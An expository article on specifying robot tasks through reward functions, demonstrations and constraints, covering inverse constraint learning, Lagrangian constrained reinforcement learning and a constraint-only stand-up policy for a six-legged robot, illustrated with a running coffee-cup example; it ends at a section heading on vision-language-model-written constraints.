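# Specifying Robot Tasks with Learned or Generated Constraints

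## Rewards, demonstrations and constraints as ways to state a robot's task

Specifying a robot's task means turning what a person wants from the robot into an explicit statement that a planner or learning algorithm can use. Engineers usually write that statement as a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour moment by moment, or record an expert doing the task and train the robot to imitate the recordings. They can also state the task as constraints, which are conditions that the motion has to meet. A person can write constraints directly, a model can generate them from language and images, or an algorithm can infer them from data.

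The *specification*, whatever its form, is only the statement that the software works from. The *intended objective* is what the person wants, including conditions they never think to mention. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a friend to make toast and doesn't think to add that the friend shouldn't break the plates.

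### A full cup on a cluttered table

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a vase. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the scene at one instant: the arm's joint angles, the cup's tilt, and the positions of the cup and other objects. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, and a *demonstration* is an expert's recorded rollout. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a rollout.

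A *constraint function* takes a state and returns a number that is at most 0 when a condition holds. "Tilt the cup no more than 30 degrees" becomes tilt − 30 ≤ 0, and "stay 10 centimetres away from the laptop" becomes 10 − distance ≤ 0. The tilt limit is a *path constraint*, which must hold throughout a stage of the task. The requirement that the cup be on its coaster when the arm lets go is a *sub-goal constraint*, which must hold only at the end of the stage.

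A formula that is adequate as a path constraint may be inadequate as a sub-goal constraint. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an industrial arm carry a cup past an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. Their orientation constraint has the form σ − cos²(tilt) ≤ 0, where a 30-degree limit corresponds to σ = 0.75. Because the cosine is squared, an upside-down cup satisfies the constraint just as an upright one does. This does no harm along a path, because a cup that starts upright cannot turn over without passing through the horizontal, where the condition fails. If the formula were used only as a sub-goal constraint, an empty cup standing on its rim would satisfy it. Path constraints can also apply to only some stages of a task. When the researchers taught the arm to pour, the cup had to stay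 upright while the arm moved it to the container and while the arm set it down on the opposite side, but not during the pouring in between.

Constraints also differ in how strictly they bind. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to each rollout separately, while a soft constraint applies it to the average over rollouts, so some may exceed it. A *constrained Markov decision process*, a sequential decision problem with limits on the expected total of one or more costs, uses soft constraints. They suit settings with randomness, where, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, the probability of a violation can rarely reach zero. However, a soft constraint that lets the cup tilt beyond 30 degrees in 1% of time steps would allow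 it to lie on its side for the whole of one trip in a hundred equally long ones.

Two kinds of software turn a specification into movement. A *motion planner* uses a model of how the arm and the cup move to compute a trajectory from a given start to a given goal, and constraint functions enter as inequalities that the solver must meet. *Reinforcement learning* produces a policy by running many rollouts, usually in simulation, and adjusting the policy towards higher return. Constraints shape the training, but afterwards they hold only as far as the policy has learned them. A planner's assurance is also limited to the planned path, and the robot may stray from it. In maze tests in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), a planner with the true obstacle map still broke the constraint in up to 6% of time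 steps because the controller following the path clipped corners.

### Why reward weights need trial and error

A reward for the cup has to cover several wishes at once, and engineers normally add them up with weights:

$$R = w_{\text{goal}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{delivered}] - w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{tilt}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tilt} > 30^\circ] - w_{\text{near}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{laptop within 10 cm}]$$

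Each bracketed term equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the penalties here accrue per second. Suppose the arm can take a quick route of 4 seconds, one of which tips the cup too far, or a careful route of 6 seconds that keeps it upright. Both stay clear of the laptop. With a time weight of 1 and a tilt weight of 3, the total penalty is 7 for the quick route and 6 for the careful one, so the best policy is the careful route. If the engineer finds the arm slow and doubles the time weight, the totals become 11 and 12. The best policy is now the quick route, which spills the coffee, even though the tilt weight hasn't changed. Doubling the time weight also halves the weight of the laptop penalty relative to time.

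Only the ratios between weights matter. *SUN* (2026) describes a robot-learning system in which a language model retunes such weights one stage at a time, and the model's prompt includes a reminder that weights of 1 and 2 express the same preference as weights of 2 and 4. Because the effect of each weight depends on all the others, anyone who adds a term has to reconsider the existing weights.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harder penalty weights become to tune as rules are added. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each rule's penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate policy for every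 combination. With the marker rule alone, all seven policies obeyed it and many also did well at the main task. With the lava rule added, only 2 of 49 policies obeyed both rules and did well at the main task. With all three rules, none of 343 did. The grid was coarse, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search would make tuning easier. But a failed run is also hard to diagnose. Deep reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so either the weights were wrong or training may have fallen short with good weights.

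Setting reward weights by hand is still common. *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026) uses six, with magnitudes from 0.002 for joint velocity to 10,000 for early termination. The researchers kept the joint-velocity and work penalties small because larger ones could have left the robot motionless early in training. They also lowered the speed weight during training so that the robot would not specialise in thin fluids, which means the schedule must be tuned too.

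Omitting the penalties does not solve the problem. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained on forward speed alone tipped by more than 30 degrees, with an estimated violation probability of 0.85. Fixed penalties reduced that probability significantly. The paper's method adapts the weights during training. It is related to Lagrangian methods, in which a person sets limits and an algorithm finds the weights.

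There is evidence that the problem can be milder. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports that, in simulated human arm movements, varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference as long as the reward had no effort term. With an effort term, too large a weight on it made the task fail, and the workable range depended on the effort model. This is consistent with the grid searches, since looking at a marker barely interferes with walking, whereas lava lies in the way. Weights need more careful tuning when the terms conflict, as speed and tilt do when the cup is full.

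### What demonstrations cost and what they leave open

An engineer who cannot write the reward can ask an expert to demonstrate the task. This takes the expert's time, and the amount varies widely. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) collected 40 human runs by keyboard for each of four simulated driving and pushing tasks in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use for their hardest tests supplies 50,000 recorded expert steps. How informative a demonstration is depends on where it starts and ends, so the algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks the start and goal states for which a new demonstration should most reduce its uncertainty about the constraint.

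The demonstrator's equipment also affects the demonstration. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with competent experts whose restrictive interface leads them to record inefficient paths to the goal. For example, a person who steers the cup with a joystick, one axis at a time, will record a staircase-shaped path. The robot could have moved diagonally, but nothing in the recording shows that the person would have preferred that.

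More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove that ambiguity. If the expert always carries the cup to the left of the vase, the right side may be dangerous, the left may be shorter, or the expert may be left-handed. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. They assume that the reward is known and attribute whatever it fails to explain to the constraint.

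### Inferring constraints from an expert

That assumption defines *inverse constraint learning*, which takes the reward as given and recovers the constraint that the expert respected while pursuing it. If the reward favours short trips and the shortest trip passes over the laptop, an expert's detour is evidence of a constraint against passing over laptops. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the reward of an expert who faces no constraints.

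Kim and colleagues turn this into a loop. The algorithm starts with a guess at the constraint and trains a policy to earn as much reward as that guess allows. It compares the places the policy visits with the places the expert visits, raises the cost of the former relative to the latter, and trains again. Formally, it looks for a cost *c* that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)$$

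where *J*(π, *f*) is the expected total of *f* over a rollout of policy π, π_E is the expert's policy, *r* is the known reward, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint. The inner training is itself a full constrained reinforcement learning problem, so each revision of the guess is expensive.

A second family of methods comes from optimal control and needs far less data. It relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any locally optimal path under constraints must satisfy under standard regularity assumptions. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, they require that

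$$\nabla J + \lambda \nabla g = 0, \qquad \lambda g = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad g \le 0$$

where *J* is now the cost of the path and *g* the constraint function. Where the cup travels straight, no small change would make the path cheaper, and λ can be zero. Where it bends around the vase, a shorter path was available, so some constraint must be pushing back, and that constraint must sit exactly at its limit. The algorithm solves for the clearance that makes the bend optimal. If the demonstrator was merely wandering, it solves for a clearance all the same. Zhang and colleagues recovered the position of a hidden wall from a single trajectory in one simulated task, getting −2.98 for a true value of −3.0. In another the estimate was −2.05 for the same true value, and there the demonstration was further from satisfying the conditions.

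The loop tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visited fit the recordings equally well. Training also commonly rewards some randomness in the policy, which gives it a small chance of reaching every reachable state. The algorithm therefore separates the policy from the expert most sharply by penalising every state the expert did not visit. The convergence argument that Gaurav and colleagues give for the idealised version of their method works in the same way, with every behaviour except the expert's ending up infeasible. One recording of the cup passing left of the vase can thus put the whole right half of the table off limits, which becomes a problem when a later task requires moving a cup there.

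Kim and colleagues address this by pooling demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint. A second expert who carries a plate along the right side shows that the right side is free. They tested the method on ten start-and-goal tasks in a maze, using a simulated four-legged robot that could pass through walls but was penalized for it. From one task's data, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed, but learning one constraint from all ten data sets approximately recovered the maze. The method requires someone to supply the reward for each task. Exact recovery is infeasible in general, since their proof of it requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action. A weaker result guarantees only that the learned policies will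 be nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks of the same kind.

Work from 2026 has removed some of these demands. Zhang and colleagues address the need for examples of unsafe behaviour, which earlier offline methods took from a second data set. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's dynamics from the safe demonstrations, perturbs the expert's actions inside that model, and keeps the variations that would have received more reward. An optimal expert would have taken those actions if they had been allowed, so the algorithm labels them as violations. This inference is strictly valid only if both the expert and the model are perfect. On five simulated robots, the resulting policies still broke the hidden constraint, but less often than those of the main earlier method (in one case, 15 times per 1,000 steps compared with 82). The method also requires a known, differentiable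 reward.

Qiu and colleagues remove the need for hand-labelled states by tracking points on objects in video. Their robot arm satisfied the learned constraints in all 1,000 simulated trials of the cup task and in all five hardware trials, where the estimated clearance was off by 4.5 centimetres. A comparison method that learned an objective but no hard constraints from the same demonstrations reached the goal every time but avoided the obstacle in only 2.1% of simulated trials. The researchers had to choose distances and orientations as the candidate constraints in advance and assume that the demonstrators moved nearly optimally.

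Papadopoulos and Vouros train a policy to favour states that resemble the demonstrated ones, without an explicit constraint. Their method too has access to the task reward. Their human demonstrators incurred a safety cost of zero in all four tasks. In the pushing task, the learned policy incurred a cost of 57, against 245 for a policy trained without regard to safety, but its task reward was −0.6, compared with 7.5 for the humans. One competing method reached a similar cost with a reward of −9, achieving safety largely at the expense of the task.

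### Other sources of a specification

All of these methods still require a competent expert and some prior statement of the expert's goal. Alternative methods get the specification from other sources. A person can state thresholds directly and let training find the weights. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and returns text or code, can write constraint functions for a planner or score a policy's behaviour. Rules in a formal logic can specify the order and timing of events. People can also judge or correct what the robot does, and an algorithm can fit a constraint to their feedback.

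Such methods always need human input, even though researchers often describe them as working "without hand-written rewards". Someone has to choose the threshold, write the instruction that the model reads, connect the symbols in a logical rule to measurements in the scene, or compare rollouts. For the cup, someone has to set the 30-degree limit, and the right limit depends on how full the cup is.

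## Training a policy on constraints alone

An engineer who knows how far a cup may tip, and how often, can specify those limits and let the training algorithm set the weights. Researchers had mostly used this technique to keep robots safe while a reward defined the task, but in 2022 Roy and colleagues argued that it could also describe the behaviour a designer wants. By 2025, a group at Sony had trained a legged robot without any reward.

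### The constrained Markov decision process and its Lagrangian

In a constrained Markov decision process, each cost *c*ₖ gives every action in each state a number, as the reward does, and has a limit *d*ₖ on its expected total. A cost might be 1 whenever the cup tilts more than 30 degrees and 0 otherwise. With *J*(π, *f*) again standing for the expected total of *f* over a rollout of policy π, the problem is

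$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi, r)\quad \text{subject to}\quad J(\pi, c_k) - d_k \le 0\ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and cannot handle the side conditions directly. The Lagrangian method moves the conditions into that number, each with its own multiplier λₖ ≥ 0:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi, r) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,\bigl(J(\pi, c_k) - d_k\bigr)$$

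This works because minimising *L* over the multipliers, with the policy held fixed, penalises only policies that break a limit. If the policy meets every limit, no bracket is positive, so multipliers of zero minimise *L*, which then equals the reward. If the policy breaks a limit, that bracket is positive, and raising its multiplier lowers *L* without bound. Maximising this minimum over policies therefore gives a policy that earns the most reward of any that meet all the limits, which is the original problem.

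The *dual problem* swaps the order:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi, \lambda)$$

For fixed multipliers, the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward *r* − Σλₖ*c*ₖ. The resulting maximum of *L* is never below the best reward available within the limits, because the extra terms in *L* are never negative for a policy that meets them. The outer minimisation gives the lowest of these upper bounds. A 2019 proof shows that this bound equals the true optimum here, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy and the lowest bound can lie above the optimum in such problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) builds on that proof.

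The slope of *L* with respect to λₖ is −(*J*(π, *c*ₖ) − *d*ₖ). Minimising means stepping against the slope, so with a step size η the update is

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J(\pi, c_k) - d_k)\bigr)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while it stays below.

In the coffee cup example, the quick route takes 4 seconds and tips the cup too far for one of them, while the careful route takes 6 seconds and never tips it too far. With a time weight of 1, the quick route scores −4 − λ and the careful route scores −6, so the arm switches to the careful route once λ exceeds 2. If the engineer doubles the time weight, the arm switches once λ exceeds 4, and training raises the multiplier λ to that level automatically. When the tilt weight was instead set by hand at 3, doubling the time weight made the arm switch to the quick route and spill the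 coffee.

The example also shows a weakness. Suppose the limit allows an average of 0.01 seconds of tipping per trip. The careful route has no tipping, so λ slowly falls below 2 and the quick route becomes best again. One update on the quick route then raises λ by 99 times as much as each careful update lowered it. The arm respects the limit on average over training, but an engineer who stops at an arbitrary moment has about a 1% chance of keeping a policy that tips the cup on every trip. The true optimum takes the quick route at random on one trip in a hundred. No value of λ makes this mixture score higher than every other policy, and at exactly 2, all mixtures of the two routes score the same.

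Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this difficulty is inherent in the method. In their smallest example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region. Every fixed pair of weights leaves one of the requirements unmet, except for a single pair that gives all policies the same score. A weighted sum therefore cannot express some tasks that constraints on the same terms express exactly. They give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and keep updating them while the agent works, so that an agent that has spent too little time in one region eventually goes there. The guarantee covers only long-run averages and assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin.

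### From penalty weights to target frequencies

A limit is easier to choose than a weight only if the designer understands its units. Few people know what a reasonable discounted sum of costs would be, and Roy and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had to train an unconstrained policy first to learn what range of totals was normal. They therefore allowed only costs that equal 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of such a cost is the share of time steps in which the behaviour occurs. A designer can then write "in lava at most 1% of the time", and can require a behaviour by limiting how often it is absent.

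Roy and colleagues tried this on a simulated video-game character with up to five rules. The character could handle each rule on its own, but with all five together it obeyed them and failed at the navigation task. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that broke no rules, and it could hardly change that behaviour without temporarily breaking one. Roy and colleagues then added a constraint that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and it learned to satisfy all the constraints. It learned fastest when the multiplier on this success constraint also scaled the original reward, which gives credit for every step towards the goal, whereas the constraint registers only arrival.

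When success is itself a constraint, the reward can be simpler. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used three reward terms for walking robots, for which designers often use ten or more. They turned joint limits, gait patterns and other requirements into more than ten constraints. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and a two-legged one, and report tuning only one reward coefficient. They say this is because a joint limit has a physical meaning and can come straight from the robot's description file, while a good penalty weight depends on the particular robot's mass and dynamics. To enforce the constraints, they used a penalty that steepens as the policy nears a limit, because they say training with Lagrange multipliers is often unstable and sensitive to the multipliers' starting values.

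Automatic weights can also interact badly with the rest of the training algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies Roy's approach to a method now common for fine-tuning large models. The method makes several attempts from the same start, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's spread. If the reward and the weighted costs are added up first, the spread depends on all the multipliers. Raising the multiplier for lava then also changes how much the reward and the battery rule count. Standardising each signal separately before weighting it removed this side effect and made training steadier, although the result no longer matches the original Lagrangian exactly. The tests covered a grid world, simulated driving and mathematics problems, but no robot arm.

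### Setting the reward to zero

The remaining step is to delete the reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had already done so in one simulation, in which an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions and had nothing else to maximise. All 100 test runs met the requirements. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, turned the idea into a general recipe for robots. With *r* = 0, and with each limit written into its constraint function *g*ₖ, the Lagrangian becomes

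$$L(\pi, \lambda) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, J(\pi, g_k)$$

This has the same form as an ordinary weighted reward, except that training sets the weights. The paper writes its constraints as *g* ≥ 0, so the signs here are reversed. It offers four templates, in which *p* is a permitted probability, *q* a measured quantity and ε its permitted size:

| Template | Constraint function | Example for the cup |
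|---|---|---|
| Timestep probability | 1[event] − *p* at one chosen step, 0 at all others | Off its coaster at the last step in at most 1% of trips |
| Timestep value | *q* − ε at one chosen step, 0 at all others | On average within 1 cm of the coaster's centre at the last step |
| Episode probability | 1[event] − *p* at every step | Tilted beyond 30 degrees in at most 1% of steps |
| Episode value | *q* − ε at every step | Average tilt of at most 10 degrees |

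When applied to the last step, the timestep templates are soft versions of sub-goal constraints. The episode templates are soft versions of path constraints. All four need to hold only on average. The episode templates also discount later steps, so early steps count for more. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and a controller that acts ten times a second, a violation ten seconds into the motion counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. An engineer who sets a limit of "at most 1%" might not expect this weighting. The discount doesn't matter when the limit is zero, as it is for most of the safety conditions in the paper's experiment.

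*Constraints as Rewards* prints its training problem as a maximum over both the policy and the multipliers, but it should be a minimum over the multipliers. While the policy violates a constraint, the constraint's term in *L* is negative and the multiplier that maximises it is zero, so if someone implemented the printed equation, the violated constraint would have no effect on training. Once the policy has slack, the term turns positive and the multiplier would grow without limit. The paper's algorithm instead subtracts a step along the gradient and then clips the multiplier at zero. This is the descent that the dual problem requires, and Roy and colleagues print it correctly as a minimum.

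When the limit on a probability is zero, the multiplier can never decrease under the exact update, because the probability cannot fall below the limit. A zero limit also violates the assumption behind Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee, which is that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack. Setting the limit to 0.001 instead allows the multiplier to decrease whenever the probability is below 0.001.

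The engineer still supplies the target, every tolerance and the code that detects each event.

### A six-wheeled robot stands up

Ishihara and colleagues tested the method on Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, four of which end in driven wheels. The robot has to rise from a random starting pose to an upright one without damaging itself. The policy sends twelve joint targets ten times a second while the wheels stay locked. Twelve pose constraints require each hip angle to be within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee extension within 0.001 metres at the last step. Another constraint requires the body to be level to within about 0.6 degrees at that step. Three more require a zero probability of, respectively, falling over, touching the floor with the body, and turning a hip joint faster than 2 radians per second.

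Earlier work on getting a fallen robot to stand up penalised its distance from the upright pose at every step. Ishihara and colleagues observe that the intermediate poses are arbitrary, and they constrain only the final one. This is closer to the intended objective, but it gives the learner almost no feedback at first. They therefore started training near the upright pose and gradually moved the starting pose further away. Roy and colleagues had earlier used a dense reward to overcome the same lack of feedback, so in both cases a person supplied guidance beyond the constraints.

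The team also trained policies on five hand-designed rewards, each combining a term for closeness to the upright pose with a penalty of 1 for falling. One gave its pose reward only at the end, one rewarded progress, and the other three scored the pose at every step. None of these policies reached the upright pose, but the constraint-trained policy did, even though the team gave it only the pose and fall constraints to make the comparison fairer. The comparison is still inexact because the rewards measured joint speeds as well as positions and the constraints did not. Only one of the five designs had an explicit weight on its pose term, listed at a single value, so the team did not search reward settings as extensively as Roy and colleagues did with their grids. The researchers do not claim that no reward would work.

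The choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as the constraints. The team's own algorithm estimates the whole distribution of future returns, which the team expected to work better when the multipliers keep changing the target. A simpler related algorithm reached a similar result more slowly. Two other constrained methods failed to learn the task with the same constraints, and in a small pendulum test both also failed when the constraint applied only to the final step.

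The team then added the constraints one at a time and averaged ten runs of each policy:

| Constraints in training | Pose score (1 is perfect) | Body contact | Peak joint speed | Final roll / pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and fall | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s | 3.9° / 5.7° |
| plus body contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s | 6.9° / 3.8° |
| plus leg speed | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s | 3.8° / 4.7° |
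| plus level body | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s | 0.06° / 0.06° |

The second row is a small example of a robot meeting its specification with an unwelcome result. Once the robot had to keep its body off the floor, its legs swung almost three times as fast, because no constraint limited their speed. Constraining the speed brought it down to 1.1 radians per second, but contact with the floor went up tenfold. Each new constraint improved the quantity it constrained, as Ishihara and colleagues say, but the policy trained with all five touches the floor slightly more often than the policy that was never trained to avoid floor contact.

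The final policy also fails to meet its specification. The robot touches the floor in 0.6% of cases, though the limit is zero. The policy's pose score corresponds to a combined deviation of about 0.12 in joint positions and speeds, but twelve positions at the edge of their tolerance would contribute little more than 0.01. The robot therefore ended either outside its tolerances or still moving. Consistent with this, the multipliers for pose, contact and leg speed rose throughout training, while the one for a level body, a constraint the policy could easily satisfy, rose and then fell.

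The researchers transferred the five-constraint policy to the real robot without further training and tried ten starting poses from the simulation and nine harder ones with the knees extended. The robot still reached the upright pose from all 19. If the trials are independent, 19 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. The robot could evidently stand up while well outside tolerances of a thousandth of a radian, so the limits guided training more than they set conditions that the robot had to meet.

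### Constraints on arms and hands

Standing up involves no manipulation, and an engineer can write the whole goal as twelve joint positions. In a manipulation task such as setting down a cup, the robot has to control an object that it can only move by touching, and the constraint functions have to refer to that object's state.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) is an early example on a real arm. A Sawyer arm had to carry a small cube as close as possible to random target positions behind a row of obstacles, while keeping the cube visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. During training, the multiplier first put all the weight on visibility. After the policy met the limit, the weight shifted until about 80% was on reaching the target. The arm learned to follow the outline of the obstacles and to turn its wrist so that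 the cube's markers faced the camera. The policy never received the camera image, and the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training, so what it learned applies to that one layout.

Hands with many joints are harder to train. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to pick up and carry a ball, and to stay inside a cylinder around the straight line to the ball. The constrained policy left the cylinder less often than unconstrained ones, both during and after training, and all the policies succeeded at least 95% of the time. The hand needed more practice when the cylinder was narrower or the limit on violations was lower.

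Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, a paper from October 2026, deal with a gap in the usual formulation. A limit on total cost permits a brief but severe violation, such as one finger bending far past its safe range, as long as the rest of the motion is clean. They therefore limit the worst single step as well. Reinforcement learning works with sums, so they rewrite the maximum as one. The software keeps a record *M*ₜ of the highest cost so far and charges only for new records:

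$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\ 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t$$

If the costs of four successive steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the charges are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the peak cost of 0.9. The policy receives *M*ₜ as an input because the charge for a given action depends on it. The limit applies to the expected peak, so an individual rollout can exceed the limit.

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the task reward and ignores safety. The second pulls the policy back towards both limits while keeping it close to the improved version, using two coefficients that rise and fall much like Lagrange multipliers. In five simulated tasks with a total limit of 35 and a per-step limit of 1, Zhou and colleagues report costs mostly below or near the total limit and fewer per-step violations than three earlier methods that they adapted to the same two limits. As expected,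 a version with only the total limit broke the per-step limit more often. The evidence is training curves from three random seeds and a demonstration of the learned grasp on a real arm and hand, for which they give no count of successes.

Both hand studies still used a reward for grasping or carrying, and Jain and colleagues also started from 25 human demonstrations. These studies support using constraints alongside a reward for the manipulation task. The evidence that constraints can replace the reward comes from Tachyon 3 and a few simple simulations.

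### Efficiency as a limit or as an objective

A constraint specifies what behaviour is good enough. It doesn't rank the behaviours that meet it, so it cannot express "as fast as possible". Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks. An engineer who cares about speed or energy can therefore either set a threshold for it or have training optimise it within the other limits.

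Suppose the arm carries the cup 1 metre at a constant speed *v*, in metres per second. The trip takes 1/*v* seconds, and the probability of a spill is 0.2*v*². An engineer using only constraints might allow at most 4 seconds and a spill probability of at most 0.02. The first limit requires *v* ≥ 0.25, and the second requires *v* ≤ √0.1 ≈ 0.316. Any speed in this range satisfies the specification. The slowest takes 4 seconds with a 1.25% chance of a spill, and the fastest takes 3.16 seconds with a 2% chance. The constraints don't rank these speeds, so the one the policy learns depends on incidental details of training. A policy that starts out slow will tend to stop improving near 0.25, and one that starts out fast will tend to stop near 0.316.

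If the engineer instead minimises the time under the spill limit, the answer is unique. The Lagrangian, written as a cost to minimise, is

$$\frac{1}{v} + \lambda\,(0.2v^2 - 0.02)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives λ = 1/(0.4*v*³). The best speed is the highest the limit allows, 0.316, so the trip takes 3.16 seconds and λ is about 79. This multiplier is the time saved, in seconds, per unit of extra spill probability, so raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.021 saves roughly 79 × 0.001, or 0.08 seconds. An engineer can use that figure to judge whether the limit is worth the extra time.

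An engineer who knew in advance to use 79 as a fixed penalty weight would get the same speed. But a weight of 40 would give 0.40 metres per second and a spill probability of 3.1%, and the right weight changes with the task. If the cup is filled higher, so that the spill probability becomes 0.4*v*², a weight of 79 gives a spill probability of 2.5%. Under the constraint, the arm slows to 0.224 metres per second, the spill probability stays at 2%, and the multiplier rises to about 112.

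Optimising an objective also has a drawback, because it pushes the policy to the limit of every constraint that conflicts with that objective. If an engineer sets 0.02 as the worst acceptable spill rate, the policy will spill at that rate on every trip, even though taking 0.8 seconds longer would cut the rate to 0.0125. An engineer who makes speed the objective therefore has to set the safety limit at a level they would accept all the time.

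Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to use as little motor power as possible while keeping up a minimum forward speed, so the task was in the constraint and the objective was efficiency. For a target of 0.3 metres per second, the policy overshot by 0.04 metres per second and had a power penalty of 90 watts. When they used a fixed weight on power instead, the robot stood still at the highest of four weights, and at the lowest it overshot by 0.24 with a penalty of 430 watts. At the best weight, it overshot by 0.06 with a penalty of 155 watts. For the slowest target, 0.1 metres per second, the best fixed weight gave a slightly lower power penalty than the constraint, 104 watts against 127.

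In the same paper, a simulated humanoid that had to walk with little effort slowed down until its score was 0.903, just above the required 0.9, whereas policies trained on reward alone scored 0.98. A quantity constrained by a threshold tends to end up at the threshold if the objective pushes it in that direction.

A robot can also meet a minimum average speed by alternately sprinting and stopping. Bohez and colleagues applied the speed requirement to every state the robot visits by replacing the single multiplier with a neural network that predicts one for each state. With a single multiplier, the policy alternated during training between moving too slowly on little power and too quickly on a lot. Using separate multipliers made it follow the target speed more closely and use slightly less power.

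### Constraints that cannot all hold

Suppose the engineer keeps the 4-second limit for the original cup but tightens the spill limit to 0.01. The arm may then move at no more than √0.05 ≈ 0.224 metres per second, so it needs at least 4.47 seconds, and no speed satisfies both limits. At least one multiplier therefore rises at every speed. At 0.24 metres per second, for instance, the policy breaks both limits and both multipliers rise.

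The two multipliers never settle, because 0.005 times the excess time in seconds, plus the excess spill probability, is at least 0.0023 at every speed. Each update therefore raises the sum of 0.005 times the time multiplier and the spill multiplier by at least 0.0023 times the step size.

The problem has no reward, so only the ratio of the multipliers affects the behaviour, and the speed can settle even as the multipliers grow. The final speed depends on the units. With plain gradient steps of equal size, the arm ends up at almost exactly 0.25 metres per second. It practically meets the time limit and spills 1.25% of the time, because an excess of half a second is a much larger number than an excess of 0.0025 in probability. If the engineer had measured time in hours, the arm would have settled near 0.224 metres per second and kept to the spill limit. When the limits conflict, choosing units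 therefore amounts to choosing weights, which the method was supposed to spare the engineer.

If there is also a reward, growing multipliers eventually outweigh it and can ruin training. Roy and colleagues showed this by giving a game character an impossible rule, never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew, the policy updates became larger, and performance collapsed. When they rescaled the multipliers so that these and the reward's weight always summed to 1, training stayed stable for the 7.5 million steps before they replaced the rule with a feasible one. Rescaling does not make an impossible rule satisfiable or identify which limit to relax.

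A rising multiplier is weak evidence of a conflict. Several of Tachyon 3's multipliers rose throughout training, yet the robot learned to stand up. A limit that no policy can meet looks much like one that the policy hasn't met yet. In the coffee example, algebra can show whether the limits conflict because the formulas for time and spilling are known. No such formulas exist for a hand touching an object, so people find conflicts by trial. Jain and colleagues at first required their simulated hand to stay strictly between its starting point and the ball, measured along the line that joins them, and the hand could not learn to grasp. It learned after they extended the permitted stretch by a tenth of its length at each end.

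## Constraints written by vision-language models and solved by a motion planner

Engineers who train a policy on constraints still have to write the tolerances and event-detection code for each task. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write such code from an instruction and a view of the scene. A motion planner then solves for the movement directly, so a new instruction is enough to specify a new task without further training.

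### VoxPoser and its maps of space

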